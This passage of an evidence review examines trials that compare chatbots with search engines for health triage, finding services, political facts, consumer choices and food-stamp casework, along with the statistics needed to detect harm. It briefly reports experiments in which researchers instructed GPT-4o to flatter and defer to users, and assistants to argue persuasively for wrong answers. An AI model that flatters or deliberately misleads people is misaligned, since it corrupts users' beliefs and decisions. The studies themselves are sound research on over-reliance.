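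ChatGPT made people more cautious, while Ada mostly helped them recognise when they could stay at home. As in the Oxford trial, the score counts dangerous and harmless mistakes equally, which could understate ChatGPT's value, but the evidence for that value is weak. The number of people who recognised an emergency rose from 15 to 20 of 22 with ChatGPT and from 14 to 18 with Ada, and neither increase was statistically significant.

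Self-care cases left the most room for improvement because people judge them so badly without help. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* describes how researchers built these cases from real patients' accounts. It reports that lay people made the right decision in 62.4% of cases overall but only 34.6% of self-care cases, compared with 46.7% of self-care cases in traditional vignettes. The no-help baseline therefore depends on who writes the cases. A tool that readily recommends staying at home will also score better on a set with many minor complaints.

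Ada's result doesn't extend to symptom checkers in general, since the researchers chose Ada for its good performance in earlier tests. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers made the right triage decision in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, compared with 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for unaided lay people. Someone who followed the worst app would do far worse than by deciding without help.

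### How people combine advice with their own view

To find out how people weigh such advice, Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 friends, relatives and acquaintances, who described their thoughts while using ChatGPT or Ada themselves. Those who were sure of their own view saw little reason to consult anything. One thought it was common sense that a vignette's symptoms came from water retention, and would not have asked the internet or an AI. Trials that require everyone to use a tool include people like this, although marginal harm concerns only those who would actually ask.

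Less certain participants used the tools to learn about causes they hadn't considered and to narrow down the possibilities, but they made the final decision themselves. They compared the advice with their past experience and accepted it readily when the two agreed. Some looked for another source to check what they had read. They trusted replies that addressed the details they had given, and lost interest when ChatGPT offered guidance that could have applied to anyone. Some found it useful that Ada estimated how many people with such symptoms had each condition, and missed these estimates in ChatGPT's replies.

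When the advice contradicted their first view or listed many serious conditions, some participants stopped evaluating it and decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. This could explain why ChatGPT pushed people in the larger trial towards more urgent care, but the 24 participants, who were acquaintances of the interviewers, are too small and unusual a group to establish that.

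Newer models are still cautious in this way. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 models up to GPT-5.2 on 45 vignettes in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, running each case ten times per model. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and accuracy didn't improve overall with later releases. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode recommended the wrong level of care in 217 of 450 runs, and in 216 of those the care it recommended was more urgent than necessary.

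The test had no human participants, and it ended in January 2026, so it doesn't cover later models. It included only two emergencies, too few to show how often a model would miss one. But it gives little reason to think that replacing the 2024 version of ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 would have raised the trial participants' scores on self-care cases.

### The Huazhong trial

A much larger trial includes the search arm that the German one lacked. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a study of 6,360 adults in mainland China that ran from April to July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then answered again after using either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine such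 as Baidu, Google or Bing. The search group was not allowed to use AI chatbots.

The design closely follows Levine and Mehrotra's, with a chatbot arm added. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced doctors and to four AI models on their own. The main outcomes are the share of participants who list the right diagnosis and the share who choose exactly the right level of care, both measured after they use the tool. With roughly 3,180 people per arm and error rates near 50%, the trial could estimate the difference between chatbot and search to within about 2.5 percentage points.

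The entry contains no results. The university registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it finished. Registration this late can't provide its usual protection against researchers choosing their outcomes or exclusions after seeing the data.

Two of the exclusions could bias the comparison. The researchers dropped people in the DeepSeek arm who finished in under 360 seconds, but in the search arm they dropped only those who finished in under 180 seconds. They also dropped people who gave answers such as "don't know". Once researchers remove people for how they behaved after assignment, the two arms may no longer be alike.

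Suppose that DeepSeek and search are equally good and that each arm has 1,000 people. In each arm, 300 people rush through in three to six minutes and are wrong 60% of the time, and the other 700 take longer and are wrong 40% of the time. The true error rate is therefore 46% in both arms. The time limits remove the 300 fast people from the DeepSeek arm but not from the search arm, so DeepSeek's error rate falls to 40% while search stays at 46%. DeepSeek then appears to prevent 60 errors per 1,000 people compared with search, when the true difference is zero.

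Different time limits could be justified because waiting for a chatbot to write its reply takes time, so five minutes in the DeepSeek arm might reflect as little effort as three minutes with a search engine. The bias could also run the other way if some of the fast chatbot users had received a clear, correct answer and accepted it. Without the number of people removed from each arm and their answers, nobody can tell which effect is larger. Huazhong University of Science and Technology lists the actual enrolment as 6,360 but doesn't say whether this includes the people it excluded.

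Removing "don't know" answers creates a different problem, because a chatbot may leave fewer people without an answer. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each arm give the right diagnosis. The other 500 might be 400 wrong answers and 100 "don't know" answers in the search arm, but 480 and 20 in the chatbot arm. Half of each arm failed to find the diagnosis, yet excluding the "don't know" answers gives error rates of 44% for search and 49% for the chatbot.

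Neither calculation captures the whole difference between these arms. The chatbot arm has 80 fewer "don't know" answers and 80 more wrong diagnoses, and a person who knows that they don't know may be more likely to see a doctor. Reporting "don't know" as a separate result would be better. If the researchers also applied the rule to the first, unaided answer, they may have removed the people with the most to gain from either tool.

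The standard protection is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a small 2026 trial, analyzed all 68 participants this way. In the German trial, Kopka and colleagues excluded three people after assignment, too few to affect a 12-point difference. The Huazhong researchers could show how much their exclusions matter by publishing the results for everyone they assigned, along with the results when the same time limit applies to both arms.

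## Two trials that found no clear difference between chatbots and search

Two randomised trials from 2025 found no clear difference between a chatbot and a search engine. One was about finding health services in Australia and the other was about political facts in Britain. A trial may find no clear difference because the two tools are about equally good, or because it had too few participants or too crude a score to tell them apart.

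### Finding health services with Copilot or Google

In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to use either Google or Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. The participants worked through five vignettes about people in rural and regional parts of the state who needed a service or a subsidy. In one, Hamid uses a wheelchair after a car accident and can't afford the taxis he needs to look for work. Participants had to list the information they would need to tell whether he qualified for a payment called Mobility Allowance, and find a phone number he could ring, given that he struggles with English.

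The vignettes contained eight tasks. Across all of them, Copilot users scored 68.2% on average and Google users 65.9%.

| Task | Copilot | Google | Copilot compared with Google (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find telehealth physiotherapy clinics (out of 2) | 1.47 | 1.40 | +0.07 (−0.22 to +0.34) |
| Find nearby aged care providers (out of 2) | 1.20 | 1.12 | +0.08 (−0.27 to +0.42) |
| Name the service for aged care applications | 84% | 58% | +26 points (+8 to +42) |
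| List criteria for Mobility Allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 | +1.24 (+0.49 to +1.91) |
| Give a helpline number for Hamid | 64% | 79% | −16 points (−33 to +3) |
| Find a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% | odds ratio 0.5 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| Identify the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% | odds ratio 1.6 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Give contact details for the subsidy agency | 40% | 50% | −10 points (−29 to +10) |

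The percentages are the shares of people who gave a fully correct answer, and the odds ratios also take partly correct answers into account.

Copilot was clearly ahead on two of the eight tasks. If the tasks were independent, two equally good tools would still differ "clearly" on at least one task about a third of the time, but on two or more only about 6% of the time. Copilot's two wins could therefore be due to luck, but that is unlikely.

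On the helpline task, by contrast, Copilot users made more errors than Google users. A correct number came from 28 of 44 Copilot users and 38 of 48 Google users, for error rates of 36% and 21%. The estimated marginal harm is about 16 percentage points, with an interval from 3 points fewer errors to 33 points more. A real increase of 16 points would be a serious harm, but the trial was too small to show whether there was one. It had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

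Copilot users also did worse than Google users on the mental health centre and the subsidy agency's contact details. All three tasks asked for an address or contact details, where a single wrong digit can make an answer useless. Across the three tasks, 52% of Copilot users' answers were fully correct, compared with 66% of Google users' answers. This pattern is only a hypothesis for another trial to test, because the tasks were grouped after the results were seen and the same people answered all three questions.

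Simmich and colleagues conclude that generative AI tools "can achieve comparable accuracy" to search engines on such tasks. Their intervals are too wide to support that as a general claim, because on most of the tasks the data are consistent with a sizeable advantage for either tool.

In an incidental result from the Queensland trial, people using Copilot scored 10 points higher than Copilot alone, which scored 58.2% when the researchers pasted in the scenarios themselves. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. The Queensland participants may have checked the linked websites, reworded their questions or tried again after an obviously wrong answer. But the researchers ran each scenario only three times, two months before the trial began, and Copilot may have improved by then.

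The participants were also unusually well equipped to search. About six in ten had a degree, three quarters lived in a major city, and they rated their own internet skills at about 8 out of 9, so Google was a strong baseline. Copilot was a weak example of AI search. The researchers chose it because it was free and needed no account, but every paid tool they tested beforehand was substantially more accurate than the free ones.

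### A score that could not register harm

The scoring is a more basic problem than the sample size, because participants earned points for correct information but lost none for wrong information. Someone who gave Hamid three phone numbers, one of them right, scored the same as someone who gave only the right one. Giving him only a wrong number scored the same as admitting to finding nothing, even though the wrong number would mislead him.

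Suppose each number a tool gives has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others. A person who copies down one number has a 50% chance of scoring the point and passes on an average of 0.5 wrong numbers. A person who copies down three has an 87.5% chance of scoring the point but passes on an average of 1.5 wrong numbers, three times as many.

This matters for the comparison because Copilot users wrote longer answers, with a median of 158 characters against 65 for Google users. Simmich and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may have favoured Copilot, whose users could paste its reply. The advantage was probably greatest on the Mobility Allowance criteria, one of the two areas where Copilot did better, because a longer list had more chances to score. Copilot users did worse on the helpline criterion even though the scoring rewarded giving several numbers.

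Some of the marking may have been too strict. A general helpline counted as a wrong answer, even though its staff might have put the caller through to the right service. Simmich and colleagues suggest that these mistakes may matter less than mistakes in clinical advice, because an office that receives a misdirected call can often help. That is less reassuring for someone who urgently needs a mental health centre.

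A better score would count wrong items and "could not find it" as separate categories, for the same reason that the Huazhong researchers should have kept their "don't know" answers. The Queensland team has the participants' written answers, so it could rescore them without a new trial. Until someone does, the 68.2% and 65.9% measure how often people found correct information with each tool, but not how often they ended up with false information.

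### Political facts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a larger comparison with 1,147 UK residents, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). About half used search engines, and the rest used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral.

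Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again.

The two topics that a person did not research serve as a no-help baseline. They show how much ratings change just because people answer twice, which Levine and Mehrotra's before-and-after trial of web search could not separate from the effect of searching. Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones by more than this baseline change, so the test could detect learning. This matters because the main result is a difference near zero, and chatbots and search would also have looked equal if the statements had been so easy or so obscure that nobody's ratings moved.

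Beliefs changed by nearly the same amount in both arms. Chatbot users were slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes on their two topics compared with 19.8 minutes for search users. A risk difference does not include this benefit.

In a separate trial of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to flatter users and defer to their views, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. They found no difference in belief change between these versions and ordinary GPT-4o. The version told to argue for a side was instructed to use only true information, so the trial is a poor guide to how a chatbot that misleads people would affect their beliefs.

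### Whether the result shows equivalence

Failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none. To show that two tools are equivalent, researchers fix an equivalence margin before they see the data, which is the largest difference they would still call negligible. They then compare the interval around their estimate with the margin. There are three possible results:

- If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the tools are equivalent for practical purposes.
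- If the whole interval lies outside it, they differ by an amount that matters.
- If the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, the question remains undecided.

Luettgau and colleagues set an equivalence margin of −0.05 to 0.05 on a log-odds scale, where a shift of 0.05 moves a 50% chance to about 51%. They estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, where positive values mean that chatbot users learned more. The interval extends beyond the margin at both ends, so by the usual rule the result is undecided.

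In the September 2025 revision of the paper, Luettgau and colleagues write that the interval "fully encloses" the margin, and they take this as further support for a null difference. But an interval encloses the margin when the data are too imprecise to show whether the true difference lies within it. A trial of 20 people might have produced an interval from −1 to 1, which would extend even further beyond the margin while showing almost nothing about the difference.

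A study of harm would only need to show something weaker, that chatbots are not worse than search by more than the margin. It wouldn't matter if they were much better, so only the lower end of the interval counts, and it would have to be above −0.05. It is −0.09, so the trial doesn't establish the weaker claim either.

Luettgau and colleagues estimate the effect of doing any research at all at 0.26 on the same scale. Relative to that effect, the interval runs from chatbots teaching people about a third less than search to about half more. Differences near zero fit the data best, but losing a third of the benefit would still matter.

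The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. To fit it inside the margin, the researchers would have needed about 5,500 people if the estimate had been exactly zero, or about 15,000 with an estimate of 0.02. They based their sample size on similar studies instead of a formal power analysis, which would have shown this beforehand.

Luettgau and colleagues also compared statistical models with and without a term for the difference between chatbots and search. Including the term did not improve the models' expected accuracy on new data, which favours the simpler account that the tool makes no difference. This is a better argument than the one about the margin, but it is limited because a small real effect may also fail to improve predictions noticeably. The comparison doesn't establish how large a difference the data can exclude.

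The analysis is Bayesian, which means it starts from assumptions about which effects are plausible, called priors, and updates them with the data. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as weak, but if the printed values are standard deviations, 95% of the prior probability is on effects between about −0.02 and 0.02, a range narrower than the equivalence margin. Priors that tight would pull any small difference towards zero. They would also normally produce a much narrower interval than the reported one, so the team may not have used the printed values.

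Later accounts of the result mostly left out its uncertainty. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the institute's public summary, describes the gains in knowledge from chatbots and search as almost exactly the same and suggests that concerns about chatbots in elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". It mentions that the trial covered one country and only short sessions with a few models. By August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was calling chatbots "as beneficial" as Google Search for political knowledge. The trial is good evidence against a large loss of knowledge from using chatbots instead of search, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally informative.

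### What the belief scores leave out

The political trial's score has a gap similar to the one in the Queensland trial's score. Participants rated only statements that the researchers had written in advance. If a chatbot invented a crime statistic and the user believed it, the score would not change unless the statistic was relevant to one of those statements. This is a considerable omission because invented facts are a main reason for worrying about chatbots.

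An average change in belief, like an average error rate, can also hide people who were misled. If a chatbot moves nine people 0.2 points closer to the truth on the seven-point scale and a tenth person 1.8 points away from it, the average change is zero.

Some of the reference answers are doubtful as well. The claim that renewables provide half of the UK's energy is listed as true, but that figure is roughly right only for electricity and far too high for energy as a whole. The list of false statements includes the claim that some scientists think lockdowns had little effect on death rates, which some researchers have argued. A participant who learned the correct position on either point would lose marks. If both tools corrected people equally often, such items would make a real difference between them harder to detect.

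An American study partly confirms the British result. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two nationally representative experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, that randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, and not substantively more or less than Google users, although they better understood the material they had researched.

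This three-arm design allows marginal harm to be measured against both no help and Google. ChatGPT was an improvement for people who would otherwise have looked nothing up, but made little detectable difference to what people learned if they would otherwise have used Google. The no-help arm also confirms that the test could register learning, as the unresearched topics did in Britain, whereas the Queensland trial had no such check.

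*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports that searches for political information through a custom-built chatbot turned up news of little relevance and could widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

Differences may also appear when people use what they learned. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025) summarises seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, who randomly assigned thousands of people to learn about a topic, such as healthier living or coping with financial scams, from a chatbot or from Google's web links. Participants then wrote advice for others. The chatbot users wrote sparser and less original advice, which other people were less likely to adopt. Less original advice isn't necessarily wrong, so this result doesn't measure how often the advice was wrong, but it shows that two tools can look alike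 on one measure and differ on another.

Newer chatbots may compare better with search on political falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked chatbots and search engines questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. But NPR and NewsGuard scored the tools' output, and the Oxford trial showed that people don't always take in what a chatbot tells them.

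### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equally large arms with error rates p₀ and p₁, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 to 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the error rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

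If search users were wrong in 15% of cases and chatbot users in 18%, there would be 30 extra mistakes per thousand people, and detecting that difference would take about 2,400 people per arm. A trial the size of the one in Queensland, with 50 people in one arm and 47 in the other, would detect it only about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% of the time it would show a difference between two identical tools.

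Serious errors are rarer and so harder to study. To detect an increase from 1% with search to 1.5% with a chatbot, a trial needs about 7,700 people per arm. That increase would still mean 5,000 more serious errors if a million people each asked one question. Seeing no serious errors in a small trial is weak evidence that they are rare. If none of 47 chatbot users makes one, the true rate could still be about 6%.

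A trial needs more people to show that a difference is negligible, meaning smaller than a chosen margin, than to detect a difference as large as that margin. If both tools have an error rate of 15% and the margin is 3 percentage points either way, the trial needs about 3,000 people per arm for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls inside the margin. Researchers also need to justify the margin in terms of harm, because a 3-point margin allows up to 30,000 additional errors per million questions.

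The Huazhong trial of DeepSeek and search engines has about 3,180 people per arm, which is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 15% to 18%. If its error rates are closer to 50%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,350 people per arm, because results vary most when right and wrong answers are equally common. Using each person's first answer as a baseline or giving everyone several vignettes can considerably reduce the number of people needed, although ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from ten people. Researchers can also include more cases in which a serious mistake is possible, as long as they don't treat the resulting error rate as the rate in everyday use.

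## Experiments on what people do when the chatbot is wrong

An average error rate can hide the cases in which a chatbot does harm. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a trial in which people use it freely mostly shows how they do when it is right. Some researchers therefore decide in advance when the AI's answers will be wrong, so that they can measure over-reliance directly.

### Choosing between two cars

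Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). They asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and, five times, to choose the better of two SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences and gave no sources.

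The first four choices were between popular cars that the tool usually described correctly. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. This made the 4Runner look like the car with the least space when it had the most.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first four choices | 95.3% | 92.3% |
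| Right on the fifth choice | 47% | 93% |
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

On the first four choices, the AI users were about as accurate as the search users and took half as long. On the fifth, their error rate was 46 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 63 points.

Average accuracy across all choices depends on how many errors the researchers plant. With one hard choice in five, the AI users were right about 86% of the time and the search users 92%. With one in twenty, the same accuracy on each type of choice would have put the two groups within a percentage point of each other. The trial would then have found no difference, even though the tool would still have misled half its users whenever a car like the Toyota came up.

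The tool's reply to the fifth question varied with the wording, so only 27 of the 51 AI users got a wrong answer. All 27 chose the wrong car, and the 24 who got a right answer all chose the right one. None of the 27 asked again about the Toyota's cargo space, even though the figure was suspiciously small for a large SUV. Afterwards, the AI users rated their tool no less reliable than the search users rated theirs.

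The search arm was small. Its published confidence interval matches 27 right answers out of 29, which leaves about ten of the 90 recruits unaccounted for. If some people gave up because searching was tedious, those who stayed may have been unusually careful. But even if all ten had used search and chosen the wrong car, 69% of the search arm would have chosen correctly, still well above 47%.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and a current chatbot that searches the web would be much less likely to confuse the two measurements. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often chatbots are wrong now, but better evidence of what people do with a fluent wrong answer. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes a larger trial in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than the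 Google users and did about as well. But this overall comparison doesn't show how people fared when ChatGPT was wrong.

### Flagging doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool and tested whether a warning would make them more careful. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates. One version showed measurements in red if their probability was 50% or less, another also showed the more probable ones in green, and a third had no colours. The researchers set up the last of three choices so that the tool's first reply often contained wrong figures with low probabilities.

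On that choice, 26% of people were right without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green. The colours worked by prompting people to ask a second question. Among people who had asked the tool to make the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw no colours.

Even with the warnings, more than 40% of people still chose the wrong car. The experiment also ensured that the wrong figures had low probabilities, which real errors don't always have. When a model assigns a high probability to a wrong figure, no red appears, and a green highlight could make the error more convincing. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same study, adds that people who saw the colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources to check.

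### Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, varied how often the AI was wrong. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit that poor households use to buy groceries. The rules are complicated. For example, a pensioner may be able to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment when a younger client without a disability can't.

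The team created 770 multiple-choice questions based on mistakes that benefit offices often make, and two experts confirmed each answer. Each caseworker answered 45 of them and was told not to use Google or a chatbot. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

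| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy | Change from no suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% | |
| 53–73% | 57% | +8 points |
| 80–93% | 73% | +24 points |
| 96–100% | 76% | +27 points |

Caseworkers did better on average even with the least accurate suggestions, but the improvement levelled off as the suggestions approached perfect accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored 65%, compared with 22% for those without suggestions, so they did not follow about a third of the correct suggestions.

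The caseworkers could hardly tell how accurate the chatbot's suggestions were. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They also didn't follow the suggestions noticeably less when more of the suggestions were wrong.

On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a right suggestion and about 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the unaided caseworkers got right. They cut accuracy on those questions by about two thirds, so many caseworkers missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

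### The break-even point

These three percentages show how accurate an AI has to be before it does more good than harm. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let a be the user's chance of being right when the AI is right, b the chance when the AI is wrong, and c the chance without the AI. With the AI, the user is right with probability

p × a + (1 − p) × b

The AI lowers the error rate only if this is greater than c. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

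p > (c − b) ÷ (a − b)

The numerator is what a wrong answer costs the user. The denominator is that loss plus a − c, the gain from a right answer. For the 35 questions, the break-even point is

(0.38 − 0.185) ÷ (0.73 − 0.185) = 0.195 ÷ 0.545 ≈ 36%

A chatbot could therefore be wrong more often than right and still help these caseworkers. They got most of these questions wrong on their own, so there were more wrong answers for good suggestions to correct than right answers for bad suggestions to spoil.

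The formula assumes that c is the same for the questions the AI gets right and the questions it gets wrong. That assumption fails here because people and AI tend to struggle with the same questions. Unaided caseworkers were right on 38% of the 35 questions, but the published averages imply about 62% on the others. Correct suggestions raised that 62% to about 84%, a gain of 22 points instead of 35. If the AI is wrong only on the first group and right only on the second, the break-even point rises to 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 22), or about 47%.

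The results for the whole test suggest a similar figure. Gosciak and colleagues fitted a straight line to the caseworkers' improvement against the chatbot's accuracy, and the line reaches zero improvement at about 48% accuracy. No caseworker saw suggestions that inaccurate, so this figure is a short extrapolation from the data.

The break-even point also varies with how hard the question is. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates for the 35 questions:

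| Questions | Gain from a right suggestion | Loss from a wrong one | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 10.5 points | 44.9 points | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 25.3 points | 31.2 points | 55% |
| Hard (20) | 45.4 points | 8.7 points | 16% |

The relevant accuracy in each row is the chatbot's accuracy on that kind of question. The first row is especially uncertain because it is based on four questions. The difference between the rows is probably also overstated, because the researchers sorted the questions by how well the unaided caseworkers answered them. A question counted as easy if those 31 people happened to answer it well, which exaggerates the loss from a wrong suggestion and understates the gain from a right one.

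Nava, a company that builds software for public services, has made a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% without the answer options. Both figures are well above 47%, so the chatbot would probably help caseworkers who otherwise had nothing to consult.

Gosciak and colleagues argue that unused right suggestions are a much larger problem than wrong ones that people follow. The figures for the 35 questions support this when the chatbot is 85% accurate. In every 1,000 answers, caseworkers would make about 230 mistakes despite a right suggestion, while wrong suggestions would turn about 30 right answers into wrong ones. Only those 30 mistakes are harm that the chatbot adds, because the other 230 are a benefit that it fails to deliver.

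Caseworkers normally have something to consult, and more than half of those in the study use Google at least once a day. With Google, c would be higher than 49%, which would raise the break-even point. In the SUV experiment, search users were right about 93% of the time, and nobody who got a wrong answer from the AI recovered from it, so b was zero. With a between 95% and 100%, the break-even point is between 93% and 98%. If half the people who got a wrong answer had caught the mistake, it would still have been between 86% and 96%. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time could therefore be clearly better than no help but worse than search.

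In practice, a is probably lower than in the caseworker experiment, which would raise the break-even point. This is because the experiment showed suggestions automatically, and experts had picked the most helpful right answer for each question. Participants in the Oxford trial had to describe the case themselves, and often failed to use a correct answer when they got one. But the caseworker experiment's experts also picked the most plausible wrong answers, so everyday errors may be easier to spot. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, so the figures may not apply to people such as a tenant handling a legal dispute alone.

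### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

The caseworkers never found out which suggestions had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two.

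When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. People tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

An assistant instructed to win an argument is probably more persuasive than a chatbot that is wrong by accident. But people who seek advice often get no feedback either. Someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and recovers may never learn whether seeing a doctor would have been wiser.

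Wrong advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

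In the second study, people without the AI declined 17% of the questions and got 28% right. People who could consult the AI declined 1% and got 10% right, yet their average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76. The Huazhong trial couldn't detect a shift like this because it excluded people who answered "don't know".

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, participants asked the AI less often and their accuracy rose to 17%, still about half the 33% accuracy of people without the AI. Larger stakes, such as a person's own health, might reduce over-reliance further, but these experiments can't show by how much. In another of the five experiments, the AI's advice appeared unasked, as AI summaries do in search results. People then declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the AI.

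The advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues measured b and c but not a. Their results show how much harm a bad answer does, but aren't enough to calculate a break-even point.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

Most of these experiments gave people an AI tool and nothing to check it against. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people both a chatbot and web search. They answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button opened Google's results, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

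Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened at least one ordinary website for every question, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy either. One possible reason is that Yazan and colleagues looked for topics on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who checked could easily find the same mistake again. They also treat 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, but concede that 2000, the chatbot's "wrong" answer, is correct on another reading. Checking may work much better for a question that an official website settles, such as one about a benefit rule.

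Participants also chose for themselves whether to check answers, and those who checked may differ from those who didn't. Comparing each person's checked and unchecked answers helps little, because 145 of the 199 participants either always or never opened a website. The same problem affects a more hopeful result, that people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers this way. But the same person did no better on questions where they visited more AI sources than usual, so people who use several AI tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

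Half the participants used a version of the chatbot with a friendly tone and emojis, and the other half used a neutral version. Those with the friendly version agreed with its wrong answers more often, but the two groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

Every group in the study had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether having both tools is better or worse than having search alone. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, by Kim and colleagues in 2024, that included a group without AI. Participants who consulted sources other than the AI agreed with it less blindly and were more accurate, but people with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

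## Legal advice: willingness to act, reported outcomes and complaint results

We found no randomised trial comparing chatbots with search engines for lay people handling a legal problem, although one may exist in a law journal or a legal-aid group's report. In the closest study, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Law students know roughly what a good answer looks like, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would affect a tenant who has received an eviction notice. The Los Angeles experiment with benefits caseworkers also tested people who knew the field, and it had no search-engine group.

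The remaining evidence on lay people covers how willing they are to act on AI advice, what they say happened when they did, and how their complaints and lawsuits ended.

### Willingness to act

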